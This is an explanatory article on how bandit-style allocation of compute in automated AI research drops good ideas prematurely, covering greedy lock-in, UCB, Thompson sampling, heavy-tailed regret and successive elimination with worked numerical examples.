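# How bandit-style allocation of research compute drops good ideas too early

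## How a research budget becomes a bandit problem, and what a false negative is

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. It is named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown average payout, and playing one machine gives information only about that machine. The gambler therefore has to divide the money between finding out which machine pays best and playing the one that has paid best so far. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between acting to reveal data and acting to generate profit, or exploration and exploitation for short.

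Automated research has run into the same problem. AI agents now propose a change to a program or a training recipe, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRIMESCIENTIST* that such agents can propose more research directions than anyone has the resources to pursue. Bandit theory offers efficient rules for dividing the budget, but these rules can drop a good idea because its first results were bad. In simple cases, we can calculate how often this happens.

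### Sixteen ideas and 64 runs

Suppose an agent wants to improve the recipe for training a language model. It has 16 ideas, such as a different optimizer or a stricter data filter, and enough compute for 64 training runs. In bandit terms, each idea is an arm, each training run is a pull of one arm, and the resulting model's score, such as its accuracy on a benchmark, is the reward.

Two training runs of the same recipe will score differently because each starts from its own seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the score over such repeated runs. An idea's true mean reward is the value its average reward would approach over endless runs. The gap, Δ, is the difference in true mean reward between the best idea and another one.

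The agent has no access to Δ, only to a handful of scores, and it cuts ideas based on those. Elimination is a decision to give an idea no further runs. The system that Yu and colleagues built eliminates a new research plan if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls more than 0.05 below the average of the branch it grew from. Starvation leaves an idea on the list but gives it too few runs to recover from a bad start. The same system can also starve a plan, because it picks plans at random with odds that favour high scores, more steeply as the budget runs down. If two tested plans have averages of 0.4 and 0.6, the odds of picking the lower-scoring one over the other are 2 to 3 at the beginning and about 1 to 58 once nine tenths of the budget is gone.

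A false negative, or premature abandonment, occurs when the allocation method eliminates an idea or gives it too little budget, and the idea would have proved good with more.

*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) compares the two settings in which theorists study such problems. In the fixed-budget setting, the experimenter sets the number of pulls in advance and has to accept whatever error probability results. The agent with its 64 runs is in this setting. In the fixed-confidence setting, the experimenter chooses a tolerable error probability and then keeps pulling until the evidence is strong enough to meet it.

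### How often the better idea looks worse

Take two ideas that differ by Δ and give each of them n runs. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has mean Δ and variance 2σ²/n. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the better idea comes out behind with probability

Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

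Let Δ be 0.5σ. With one run each, the agent prefers the worse idea about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Four runs each reduce the error rate to 24%, and sixteen reduce it to 8%. Getting to 5% takes 22 runs each, so comparing a single pair of ideas uses 44 of the 64 runs. The number needed grows with the square of σ/Δ, so an idea with half the advantage takes four times as many runs to recognise.

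These values are realistic. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 25 text collections and repeated the largest runs with three seeds. The standard deviation between repeats reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some collections. With that much noise, an idea that adds one percentage point of accuracy has Δ = 0.5σ. Running each idea only once is also common. In the standard loop for automated research, as described in *Rehearse* (2026), the agent trains each candidate once, keeps the change if the metric improves and discards it otherwise.

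If sixteen ideas get four runs each and the best one leads every other by 0.5σ, each rival has a 24% chance of finishing ahead of it. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) gives the usual bound on the chance of missing the best idea when the budget is split equally, which is the sum of the pairwise error probabilities. Here that sum is 15 × 24%, or 3.6, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it exceeds 1. By direct calculation, the best idea fails to finish first about 74% of the time.

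### Four causes of a wrong early verdict

More runs reduce only the errors caused by noise, which the formula covers, and only if the runs are independent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small set of test questions. Given the variances they measured, a set of 16 questions can detect only differences of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points or more. Scoring the same rewrite again on the same 16 questions would not help much, because most of the noise comes from the choice of questions.

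An idea may also start badly and improve late. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times during a run, so the leader at an intermediate checkpoint did not always finish best. Muon led when the amount of training text per parameter was small, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the standard ratio. An agent that tested all three only on short runs would drop Kron and Soap, and more short runs would only increase its confidence in that mistake. Slow starters are a well-known problem in hyperparameter tuning.

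A bug or a bad setting can also make a good idea score badly. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, lists missing data normalization, wrongly extracted answers and bugs that corrupt the results among the causes of missed findings. Under-tuning is harder to spot than a bug because the code runs and the number looks plausible. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW, the usual choice, works best with about 0.1. Testing Lion at AdamW's setting would therefore understate how well Lion can perform.

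Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training a small model up to twice as fast. Researchers had under-tuned the old method, AdamW, so the new methods looked better than they were. An agent makes the opposite mistake when it spends most of its budget tuning its current recipe and then gives each new idea one run with inherited settings, which makes the new ideas look worse than they are.

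The score itself may also not measure what the agent is after. Researchers test on small models because large ones are expensive. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 text collections using models of about 150 million parameters, and in about 80% of pairs the better collection was the same as when they trained models with a billion parameters. There are 300 pairs, so the small models ranked around 60 the wrong way. Some of that is noise, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models of any size gave almost no guidance. On several other benchmarks, the researchers scored small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer instead of the share of questions they got right, and more than 80% of the decisions were correct with 0.01% of the compute of the large runs.

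### Why an underrated idea stays underrated

Chance can make a poor idea look good in early runs as easily as it can make a good idea look poor. The agent gives an overrated idea more runs, which pull its average back down, but it stops running an underrated idea, so no later result can correct the low estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. For a research agent, those are likely to include the most valuable ideas.

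Learners can underestimate an option even if they never drop it and only sample it less after a bad start. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from an option with a true mean of zero and σ = 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, one more. The learner's final estimate is the average of all the draws. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. Over many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of them are below the true mean. The bias grows in proportion to the noise and shrinks as samples accumulate. Learners who update by Bayes' rule, and so account for sample size, show no bias on average, although most of them still underestimate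 the option.

Extra runs expose overrated ideas only if the runs bring fresh evidence. Hu and Tang's loops used the same test questions in every round. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 unseen ones. Every later idea may then have to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this, but could not establish that it made the loops miss real improvements.

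Safeguards in current systems mostly protect against crediting an idea that scored well by luck. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that first measures how much the score varies between seeds. It judges each change on one seed, then re-runs its best result on new seeds before crediting it. An idea whose only seed was unlucky never becomes the best result, so the agent does not re-run it. In experiments reported in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent kept 47 versions and discarded 46, without allowing a margin for noise. Only three of those 46 were re-runs of an unchanged version to see how much the score varied by chance.

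### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The false-negative rate is the share of good ideas that the agent abandons. The false-omission rate is the share of abandoned ideas that were good. The two rates have the same numerator but can differ greatly. If an agent screens 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and keeps 50, it could abandon every good idea, for a false-negative rate of 100%, and still have a false-omission rate of only about 2.1% (20 of 950).

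| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak ideas | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| All ideas | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is 10 out of 20 good ideas, or 50%. The false-omission rate is 10 out of 950 dropped ideas, or about 1%. Anyone who reviews the dropped ideas will find that almost all of them are bad and may well conclude that the screening works, even though it dropped half of the good ones. An agent that dropped all 1,000 ideas would still have a false-omission rate of only 2%. Spot checks don't help much either, because a random sample of 100 of the 950 dropped ideas would contain about one good idea on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

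The false-omission rate depends heavily on how common good ideas are. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after the first rewrite had fixed the obvious faults of the starting instruction, between 4% and 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the task and the model. At the low end, nearly any rule for dropping ideas will have a low false-omission rate, simply because few ideas are good to begin with.

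A stricter standard of proof is the natural response to so many harmful rewrites, but it produces more false negatives. Hu and Tang tested a rule that accepted a rewrite only if it passed a significance test at the 5% level. On a question-classification task, loops using this rule ended 7.4 points (smaller model) and 12.3 points (larger model) below loops that simply kept whatever scored better, giving up most of the available gain.

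### Why dropping ideas early is often right

Compute spent on a weak idea can't be spent on a strong one. Denrell and March see the same trade-off in their own remedies, since anything that protects good options from hasty rejection also makes people more likely to persist with poor ones.

Giving each of the sixteen ideas four runs identified the best one 26% of the time. Suppose the agent instead runs every idea once, keeps the top four, and gives each survivor twelve of the remaining 48 runs, choosing the winner on those twelve. The first round eliminates the best idea about 58% of the time. When the best idea survives, it wins the second round about 76% of the time, so the overall chance of choosing it rises to 32%.

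## Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling: losing the better of two options

An agent that runs sixteen ideas once each and keeps the top four makes one irreversible cut, at a time fixed in advance. The classic bandit algorithms instead choose again after every pull, using all the results so far, and are designed to maximize total reward. Theorists score them by regret, the total reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time. Each pull of a worse arm increases regret by the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's.

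### Greedy lock-in

The greedy rule pulls every arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) illustrates its weakness with two arms that pay either 1 or 0. The better arm pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the worse arm on 10%. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the better arm pays 0 on its first pull and the worse arm pays 1. The better arm's average is then 0. The worse arm's average will fall towards 0.1 but can never reach 0, because that arm has already paid 1 once, so greedy never pulls the better arm again.

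Research ideas are rarely that far apart. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the same bad start has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Another 20% of the time, both arms fail at first, and greedy picks between them at random until one succeeds, then stays with that one. The worse arm succeeds first in 45% of those cases. So greedy ends up on the worse arm at least 29% of the time, not counting cases where both arms start with a success. Over 1,000 pulls, each such mistake loses about 100 successes. Telling these two arms apart with an error rate of 5% would take about 133 pulls of each, but greedy can commit after one pull of each.

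*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that greedy's final choice depends on a single comparison. Suppose every result that each arm would ever give were fixed in advance, and a running average were calculated after each pull. Greedy settles on the arm whose running average has the highest low point. For an arm with a success rate of 0.6, the running average falls to 0.5 or less at some point in 80% of such sequences, and in 64% it does so within the first two pulls. Later successes would not raise that low point, which makes this an extreme case of the hot stove effect.

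Sometimes a learner knows enough about the problem to avoid staying stuck on a worse arm. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study learners that know which sets of mean rewards are possible but not which set is true. They define a decoy as a possible but false set of means whose best arm is not actually the best and has the same mean as in the true set. A learner that keeps pulling this arm gets the results it would expect if the decoy were true, so it never discovers its mistake.

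Slivkins and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible sets is finite and greedy starts with one pull per arm, the presence of a decoy gives greedy a positive probability of staying on the decoy's arm forever. They also prove, again for finitely many possible sets, that greedy's expected regret grows only logarithmically with time if there is no decoy. The guaranteed probability of lock-in can be tiny when there are many arms, so the theorem does not show that lock-in is common. However, in most of the standard problem classes they examined, nearly every instance has a decoy.

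Suppose an agent's current recipe scores 70% and, as far as the agent knows, that could be the best score any idea on its list can reach. The agent can get stuck on this recipe, because running it again will never reveal that a better idea exists. But if the agent knows that one of its ideas reached 75% elsewhere, even without knowing which one, it can rule out 70% as the best, and a greedy agent that uses this knowledge will keep looking.

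### An optimal player can give up too

Greedy puts no value on information, but even a player who calculates that value perfectly can abandon the better arm for good. Rothschild (1974) showed this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, where the player is a seller who does not know how well a product will sell at each price, and each price is an arm. The seller updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted profit, yet still has a positive probability of settling on the worse price for ever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, derived the same kind of incomplete learning for a general class of discounted bandit problems.

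A small example shows why this is rational. A player can pull a familiar arm that succeeds half the time, or a new arm whose success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal odds at the start. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per pull. The optimal policy is to pull the new arm until its failures outnumber its successes by m, which depends on γ, and then switch permanently to the familiar arm. If the new arm's success rate is 0.6, this policy still abandons it with probability (0.4/0.6)^m.

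| Discount factor γ | Excess of failures at which the player quits (m) | Share of good arms lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% |

The impatient player, with γ = 0.9, switches to the familiar arm when the new arm has two more failures than successes. At that point, the odds that the new arm is the good one are 4 to 9, and its next pull has an expected reward of 0.46, against 0.50 for the familiar arm. A player who stays with the new arm gives up that difference immediately. The possible benefit is an extra 0.1 per pull, but only if the arm is good, and a reward ten pulls away counts for about a third of one today. Pulling the familiar arm gives no information about the new one, so the calculation stays the same on every later pull.

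A false-negative rate of 44% can therefore be part of the best possible policy. It results from what the player is trying to maximise, not from a statistical error, so a better algorithm would not help. An agent whose budget ends tonight is in much the same position. A lab that will use the winning recipe for years ought to be far more patient, but an agent it has set to maximise tonight's score will not be that patient.

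### UCB and Thompson sampling

Two families of rules avoid permanent lock-in. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus is larger for arms with few pulls. In the form that Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) use in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, adapted here to noise σ, round t goes to the arm with the highest value of

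μ̂ᵢ + σ √(2 log f(t) / Nᵢ), where f(t) = 1 + t (log t)².

Here μ̂ᵢ is the average reward of arm i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and log is the natural logarithm. While the learner isn't pulling an arm, its Nᵢ stays the same and f(t) keeps growing, so the arm's bonus rises without limit and the learner must eventually pull it again.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, relies on chance instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each arm's true mean, draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For arms that either succeed or fail, and with all success rates equally plausible at the start, the draw for arm i is

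θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Sᵢ, 1 + Fᵢ),

where Sᵢ and Fᵢ are its successes and failures so far. The Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and narrows as results accumulate. Every arm always has some chance of producing the highest draw.

Greedy got trapped when the arm with a success rate of 0.6 failed at the start and the arm with a rate of 0.5 succeeded. After the same start, Thompson sampling still gives the better arm the next pull with probability 1/6. That probability rises to about 1/4 as the worse arm's distribution narrows around 0.5, so the better arm is soon pulled again.

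A longer run of bad luck keeps the better arm waiting longer. If it has failed on all n of its pulls while its rival's estimated success rate has settled near 0.5, its chance of getting any particular pull is (1/2)^(n+1). After five failures it waits about 64 pulls on average for the next attempt, and after ten failures about 2,000. The arm can still be chosen after ten failures, but a budget of a few hundred pulls will probably run out first.

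Similar arithmetic makes UCB leave an arm unpulled for long periods. If an arm's average stays 1.5σ below the leader's score, the arm gets its next pull when log f(t) reaches 1.5² × Nᵢ/2. That happens around round 260 if the arm has had 8 pulls, and around round 400,000 if it has had 16. The wait grows exponentially with the number of pulls behind the low average, because the arm's bonus grows only with the square root of log f(t).

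### Rare and very long failures

How often this happens depends on how fast the wait grows with each failure compared with how fast the probability of those failures shrinks. Both change exponentially. In the Thompson example, each further failure doubles the wait, and an arm with a success rate of 0.6 has a 0.4 chance of that failure. The probability of a wait of x pulls is therefore roughly x^(−1.32), since 0.4 = 2^(−1.32). This probability falls slowly as x grows. A wait twice as long is only 2.5 times rarer, whereas doubling an outcome's distance from the mean of a normal distribution can make it thousands of times rarer.

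Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this is a general property of the algorithms that theorists consider best. The Lai–Robbins bound gives the slowest rate at which average regret can grow. For two arms with normal noise and gap Δ, it requires about 2σ² log T/Δ² pulls of the worse arm over T rounds. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if it attains this bound. Thompson sampling does, and so does KL-UCB, a version of UCB with a bonus fitted to the type of reward. For many types of reward, including normally distributed ones, the probability that an optimized algorithm's regret exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x, up to a regret proportional to T. The result does not determine the constant in front of 1/x.

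The argument is short for normal noise. Let the two arms have means μ₁ > μ₂, and suppose that the early results of the better arm happen to look as if its mean were some lower value m, below μ₂. An optimized algorithm gives an arm with mean m only about n = 2σ² log T/(μ₂ − m)² pulls, and nothing in the data distinguishes the unlucky arm from an arm that really has that mean. So it too gets n pulls, and the worse arm gets all the rest. The probability that the better arm produces such results for n pulls is about exp(−n(μ₁ − m)²/2σ²). Substituting for n gives

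T^(−r), where r = ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))².

As m falls further below both means, r approaches 1 and the probability approaches 1/T. The most likely way to lose the best arm is therefore to get a few extremely bad results from it at the very start.

This loss is much less likely to come from overestimating the worse arm than from underestimating the better one. The worse arm would have to keep returning unusually high rewards for most of T pulls, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T. Underestimating the better arm enough to cause the same loss takes only about log T bad results. Fan and Glynn confirm this by showing that, in runs with very large regret, the average rewards observed from the worse arms are almost certainly close to their true values.

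Some kinds of reward give regret a lighter tail than 1/x. For arms that succeed or fail, Fan and Glynn's formula gives an exponent of log(1 − p₁)/log(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the best and second-best arms. For 0.6 and 0.5 that is 1.32, the same as in the Thompson calculation. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that the condition behind the 1/x law also fails for the class of all rewards within a fixed range, which would cover most benchmark scores. But the tail is only slightly lighter when two ideas are close, which is when a false negative is already hardest to avoid. For success rates of 0.51 and 0.50, the exponent is 1.03.

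A probability of 1/x means that, over 10,000 pulls and ignoring constants, about one search in 10,000 spends nearly its whole budget on the wrong arm. This risk is negligible for a single search. The more practical danger in Fan and Glynn's results is that the tail gets much heavier when the algorithm's assumptions about noise are slightly wrong.

If KL-UCB assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the exponent of the tail becomes σ²/σ₀². An agent that assumes half the true standard deviation therefore has an exponent of 1/4. On the same crude scale, its chance of losing most of a 10,000-pull budget rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. If the noise is normal, an agent that estimates the standard deviation from three seeds will underestimate it by at least this much about 22% of the time.

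Dependence between successive results has a similar effect, even if the agent knows the variance exactly. Fan and Glynn model arms where each result carries over a fraction β of the previous result's deviation from the mean. With β = 0.5, the exponent falls to about 1/3. Research runs can easily depend on one another in this way. If a bug in the code for a new idea spoils its first three runs, the algorithm will treat the three bad results as independent evidence against the idea.

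### What more exploration costs

Fan and Glynn propose a simple fix, exploring more than the minimum. In the UCB formula for normal noise, they multiply the quantity under the square root by 1 + b, where b is above zero. The tail then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and the average number of pulls spent on worse arms also rises by a factor of 1 + b. In simulations with 7,000 pulls and a gap of 0.1σ, the tail exponents were close to the predicted 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 as b rose from 0 to 0.75.

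The wider bonus also works when the agent underestimates the noise, as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance. If the true standard deviation could be twice the assumed one, the agent needs b = 3.

Over a long horizon this protection takes a small share of the pulls, because the number it needs grows only with log T. For 10,000 pulls and a gap of 0.5σ, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 74 pulls of a worse arm. With b = 1 the number is about 147, and with b = 3 it is about 295, or 3% of the budget. But these numbers are for each worse arm, so with fifteen worse arms, b = 3 would use 44% of the 10,000 pulls.

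A research agent rarely has close to 10,000 training runs. With 16 ideas and 64 runs, even the ordinary UCB bonus is too large to be useful. After four runs of each idea, it is 1.87σ, nearly four times the 0.5σ gap between the best idea and the rest. UCB would therefore split its runs almost evenly and rarely drop an idea, but it would have little evidence for choosing a winner at the end. An equal split finds the best idea only about a quarter of the time, as calculated earlier.

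Zhou and colleagues start every arm with some imaginary pulls and successes, so that greedy drops an arm only after more bad results. Each arm's score is (S + α)/(N + β), where S and N are its real successes and pulls and α and β are the imaginary ones. Regret then has two parts. The regret from locking in to a worse arm grows with the length of the search but shrinks exponentially as α rises, while the regret from continuing to pull weak arms grows only in proportion to α.

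For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, with 1,000 pulls and β = 0, their formulas give a best α of about 4.5. This lowers the chance of lock-in from at least 29% to about 1%, and the expected loss from at least 29 successes with plain greedy to about 6. By the same formulas, plain greedy does better in searches shorter than 24 pulls, and halving the gap between the success rates roughly quadruples that threshold. The ideal α depends on the success rates, which the agent does not know. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that do not need this information, and report that their calibrated rules matched or beat Thompson sampling across a wide range of problems. Any fixed α still leaves some chance of permanent lock-in. They accept that chance because, in a search that ends, removing it entirely would lose more successes than it saves.

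### Many ideas and few runs

Bayati and colleagues study bandits with many arms, meaning at least √T arms for T pulls. Sixteen ideas with 64 runs is twice the threshold of √64 = 8. UCB does badly in this regime because even trying every arm once uses too many pulls.

In a simulation with arms whose true means were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with a noise of 1, greedy did better than both UCB and Thompson sampling over 400 repetitions. The best method ran greedy on a random subset of about T^(2/3) arms and never tried the others. With T = 10,000 pulls and 1,000 arms, it would discard 536 arms untested, including about 54% of the best ones.

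Greedy can lose good arms and still have low regret because other good arms can replace them. When the current arm's average drops below another arm's, greedy switches, and it keeps switching until it reaches an arm whose average stays high. Bayati and colleagues call this free exploration. Suppose greedy loses each good arm half the time, independently. If there is one good arm, greedy fails half the time. If there are ten, it loses all of them in about one search in a thousand. The false-negative rate is 50% in both cases, so low regret is not evidence that an algorithm keeps good arms.

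Jedor and colleagues put the same idea into a bound on greedy's regret. When the reward noise is at most 1, one term of the bound is T exp(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of arms whose means lie within ε of the best. This term shrinks quickly as N grows. If only the best arm itself is in that range, N is 1 and the term stays above 0.6T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Their results also cover options that vary along a continuous scale, where those close to the best are nearly as good. In one such case, greedy has a stronger guarantee than MOSS for searches of up to about 12,000 pulls, even though MOSS has the best possible long-run rate.

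### When an idea has no substitute

Much of the work that research agents do resembles the many-arms case. Learning rates lie on a continuous scale, so if the agent wrongly rejects one value, a nearby value will do nearly as well. The same often holds for thresholds in a data filter or wordings of a prompt. With dozens of such variants and a few runs for each, an agent should drop ideas quickly and accept losing some good ones.

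The independence assumption may not hold, however, because a fault in the agent's setup can affect all the substitutes at once. If the agent tests Lion at AdamW's weight decay, ten variants of Lion will look as poor as the original, so trying more variants would not help.

An idea is irreplaceable when nothing else on the list comes close to it. In the example of sixteen ideas where one leads all the others by 0.5σ, an agent that loses the leader has only fifteen equally inferior ideas to choose from. New architectures or training objectives may well be irreplaceable in this way, though no one can be sure before testing them. The many-arms results assume that many arms are close to the best, so they don't apply if the best idea is an outlier.

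Ideas also aren't substitutes for one another when their gains add up. In the standard bandit problem, the learner needs only one good arm because each pull uses a single arm. But a training recipe can combine a better optimizer with a cleaner data set and a better learning-rate schedule. If ten ideas would each add one percentage point and the agent wrongly drops half of them, it loses five points.

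## Successive elimination: dropping options with a stated error probability

When an idea has no close substitute, the agent needs a limit on the probability of dropping it, and successive elimination provides one. The experimenter chooses an error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm drops arms until one remains, and the probability that it drops the best arm is at most δ. This is the fixed-confidence setting, so the number of pulls depends on the results.

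Paulson introduced elimination rules of this kind in 1964. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave the bandit version that later work builds on. It repeats three steps:

1. Pull every surviving arm once.
2. Compute each survivor's average reward and a confidence interval around it.
3. Drop every arm whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of the arm with the highest average.

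After n rounds, every survivor has had n pulls. Its interval extends on either side of its average by the radius

Uₙ = σ √(2 ln(4Kn²/δ) / n),

where K is the number of arms at the start. Even-Dar and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and use a slightly different constant. The form given here suits normal noise with a known σ.

With 20 arms and δ = 0.05, the radius is 3.84σ after one pull, 1.55σ after ten and 0.58σ after a hundred. Successive elimination drops an arm only when its average trails the leader's by two radii, which is 3.1σ after ten pulls each.

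### Why the best arm survives

For one arm in one round, the probability that the average misses the true mean by more than Uₙ is at most 2 exp(−nUₙ²/2σ²). Substituting the formula for the radius Uₙ gives a bound of δ/(2Kn²).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The sum of 1/n² over all rounds is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the probability that a given arm's interval ever misses is at most 0.82δ/K. The probability that any of the K arms' intervals ever misses is therefore at most 0.82δ.

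If every interval always contains its arm's true mean, the best arm's upper bound is always at or above its true mean. Every other arm's lower bound is at or below its own true mean, which is lower than the best arm's. The best arm's upper bound therefore never falls below another arm's lower bound, so the algorithm never drops the best arm.

The true risk of losing the best arm is smaller than δ, because only an average that is too low for the best arm or too high for a rival can harm the best arm. These misses make up half of the total. With δ = 5%, the bound on losing the best arm is about 2%.

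A rule this cautious can still earn a good total reward. For two arms, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the regret of the elimination rule after t rounds grows no faster than √(t log T), where T is the length of the search. If the learner fixes the length of the trial period in advance, the corresponding bound grows as T^(2/3).

### Checking after every run

The n² inside the logarithm corrects for repeated checks. Suppose an agent compares two equally good ideas and applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every round. With one check, it finds a false difference 5% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to about 19%, and with a hundred, to about 37%. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, but the total grows by less than 5% per check because successive averages share most of their data.

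An agent that drops an idea at the first alarm can't reverse the decision when later results contradict it. If one idea is only very slightly better than the other, almost half of these alarms will lead the agent to drop the better one.

With unlimited checks, the ordinary test is certain to find a false difference between two equal arms, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that their difference, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* (Jamieson, Agnew and Kaftan, 2018) gives the example of software that compares two versions of a web page and recomputes the test after every visitor. Successive elimination avoids the problem by raising its threshold as the number of rounds grows. After 100 rounds with 20 arms, its intervals extend 5.8 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with 1.96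 for an ordinary 95% interval.

Even a single test at the end can produce too many false positives if a bandit algorithm collected the data. In *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) simulated identical arms and found that a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% reported a difference 10.8% of the time in one setting. The hot stove effect had kept the averages of unlucky arms too low. Successive elimination instead gives an unlucky arm as many pulls as the leader until it drops that arm.

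### Why 650 pulls instead of 40

Suppose the agent has 20 ideas and the best one leads every other by Δ = σ, twice the gap in the earlier sixteen-idea example. Let δ be 0.05.

If every interval holds, the best arm's average is at least its true mean minus Uₙ, and a rival's average is at most its true mean plus Uₙ. The drop rule needs a further two radii between the averages. As Jamieson and colleagues show, elimination is therefore certain once Δ ≥ 4Uₙ. Here that means

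n ≥ 32 ln(1600n²),

and the smallest n that satisfies it is 651.

A conventional experiment would need far fewer runs. The agent could plan one comparison of the best idea with each of its 19 rivals, and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons. For a one-sided test with error probability 0.05/19 and a 95% chance of detecting a gap of σ, the standard formula gives

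n = 2(2.79 + 1.645)² ≈ 39.3,

or 40 runs per idea.

Repeated checks explain only part of the difference. If the algorithm checked its confidence intervals only once, at a time fixed in advance, it would need 32 ln(800), or 214 pulls. Checking after every round triples that number. The rest of the increase, from 40 to 214, comes from the intervals. The conventional test uses the difference between two averages and accepts a 5% chance of failing to drop a given weak idea. The interval method allows for both averages being wrong by a full radius in opposite directions, and it must drop all 19 weak ideas whenever the intervals contain the true averages.

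| Method | Pulls per idea | Pulls for 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test, 95% chance of dropping a given weak idea | 40 | 800 |
| Intervals checked once, elimination certain if they hold | 214 | 4,280 |
| Intervals checked every round, elimination certain if they hold | 651 | 13,020 |
| Intervals checked every round, averages equal to the true means | 138 | 2,760 |

The last row is closer to what an agent would experience than the worst-case figure of 651. If the observed gap equals the true gap, the algorithm drops the weak ideas when Δ = 2Uₙ, after about 138 pulls each.

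Checking less often can help. *Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits* (2025) analyses a version that checks only at the end of long rounds and halves the tolerated error each round. An idea that trails by exactly σ is certain to be eliminated at the first check, after about 236 pulls, but one that trails by slightly less may not be eliminated until the second check, at about 1,120.

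A better formula for the radius also saves some pulls. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* replaces log(n²) with a term that grows like log log n, about as slowly as the law of the iterated logarithm allows. Using this formula for each of the 20 averages would reduce the number of pulls from 651 to about 490.

### How much of the price is unavoidable

Emilie Kaufmann, Olivier Cappé and Aurélien Garivier also prove in that paper that every algorithm with a guaranteed error rate needs a minimum number of pulls. Suppose an arm is worse than the best by Δ, and a second world is identical except that this arm is slightly better than the original best arm. An algorithm with error probability δ has to reject the arm in the first world and choose it in the second. It can tell the two worlds apart only by pulling that arm.

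For normal noise, this argument shows that each arm needs at least (2σ²/Δ²) ln(1/(2.4δ)) pulls on average. The best arm needs the same number as its closest rival. With 20 ideas and a gap of σ, the minimum is 4.2 pulls per idea, or 85 in total.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, obtain a stronger bound by considering worlds in which the best arm and a rival both change. When all the gaps are equal, their formula for normal noise reduces to

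(2σ²/Δ²) (1 + √(K−1))² (1−2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ).

For the 20 ideas this is 152 pulls, about 28 for the best idea and 6.5 for each of the others. Successive elimination would typically use 18 times as many.

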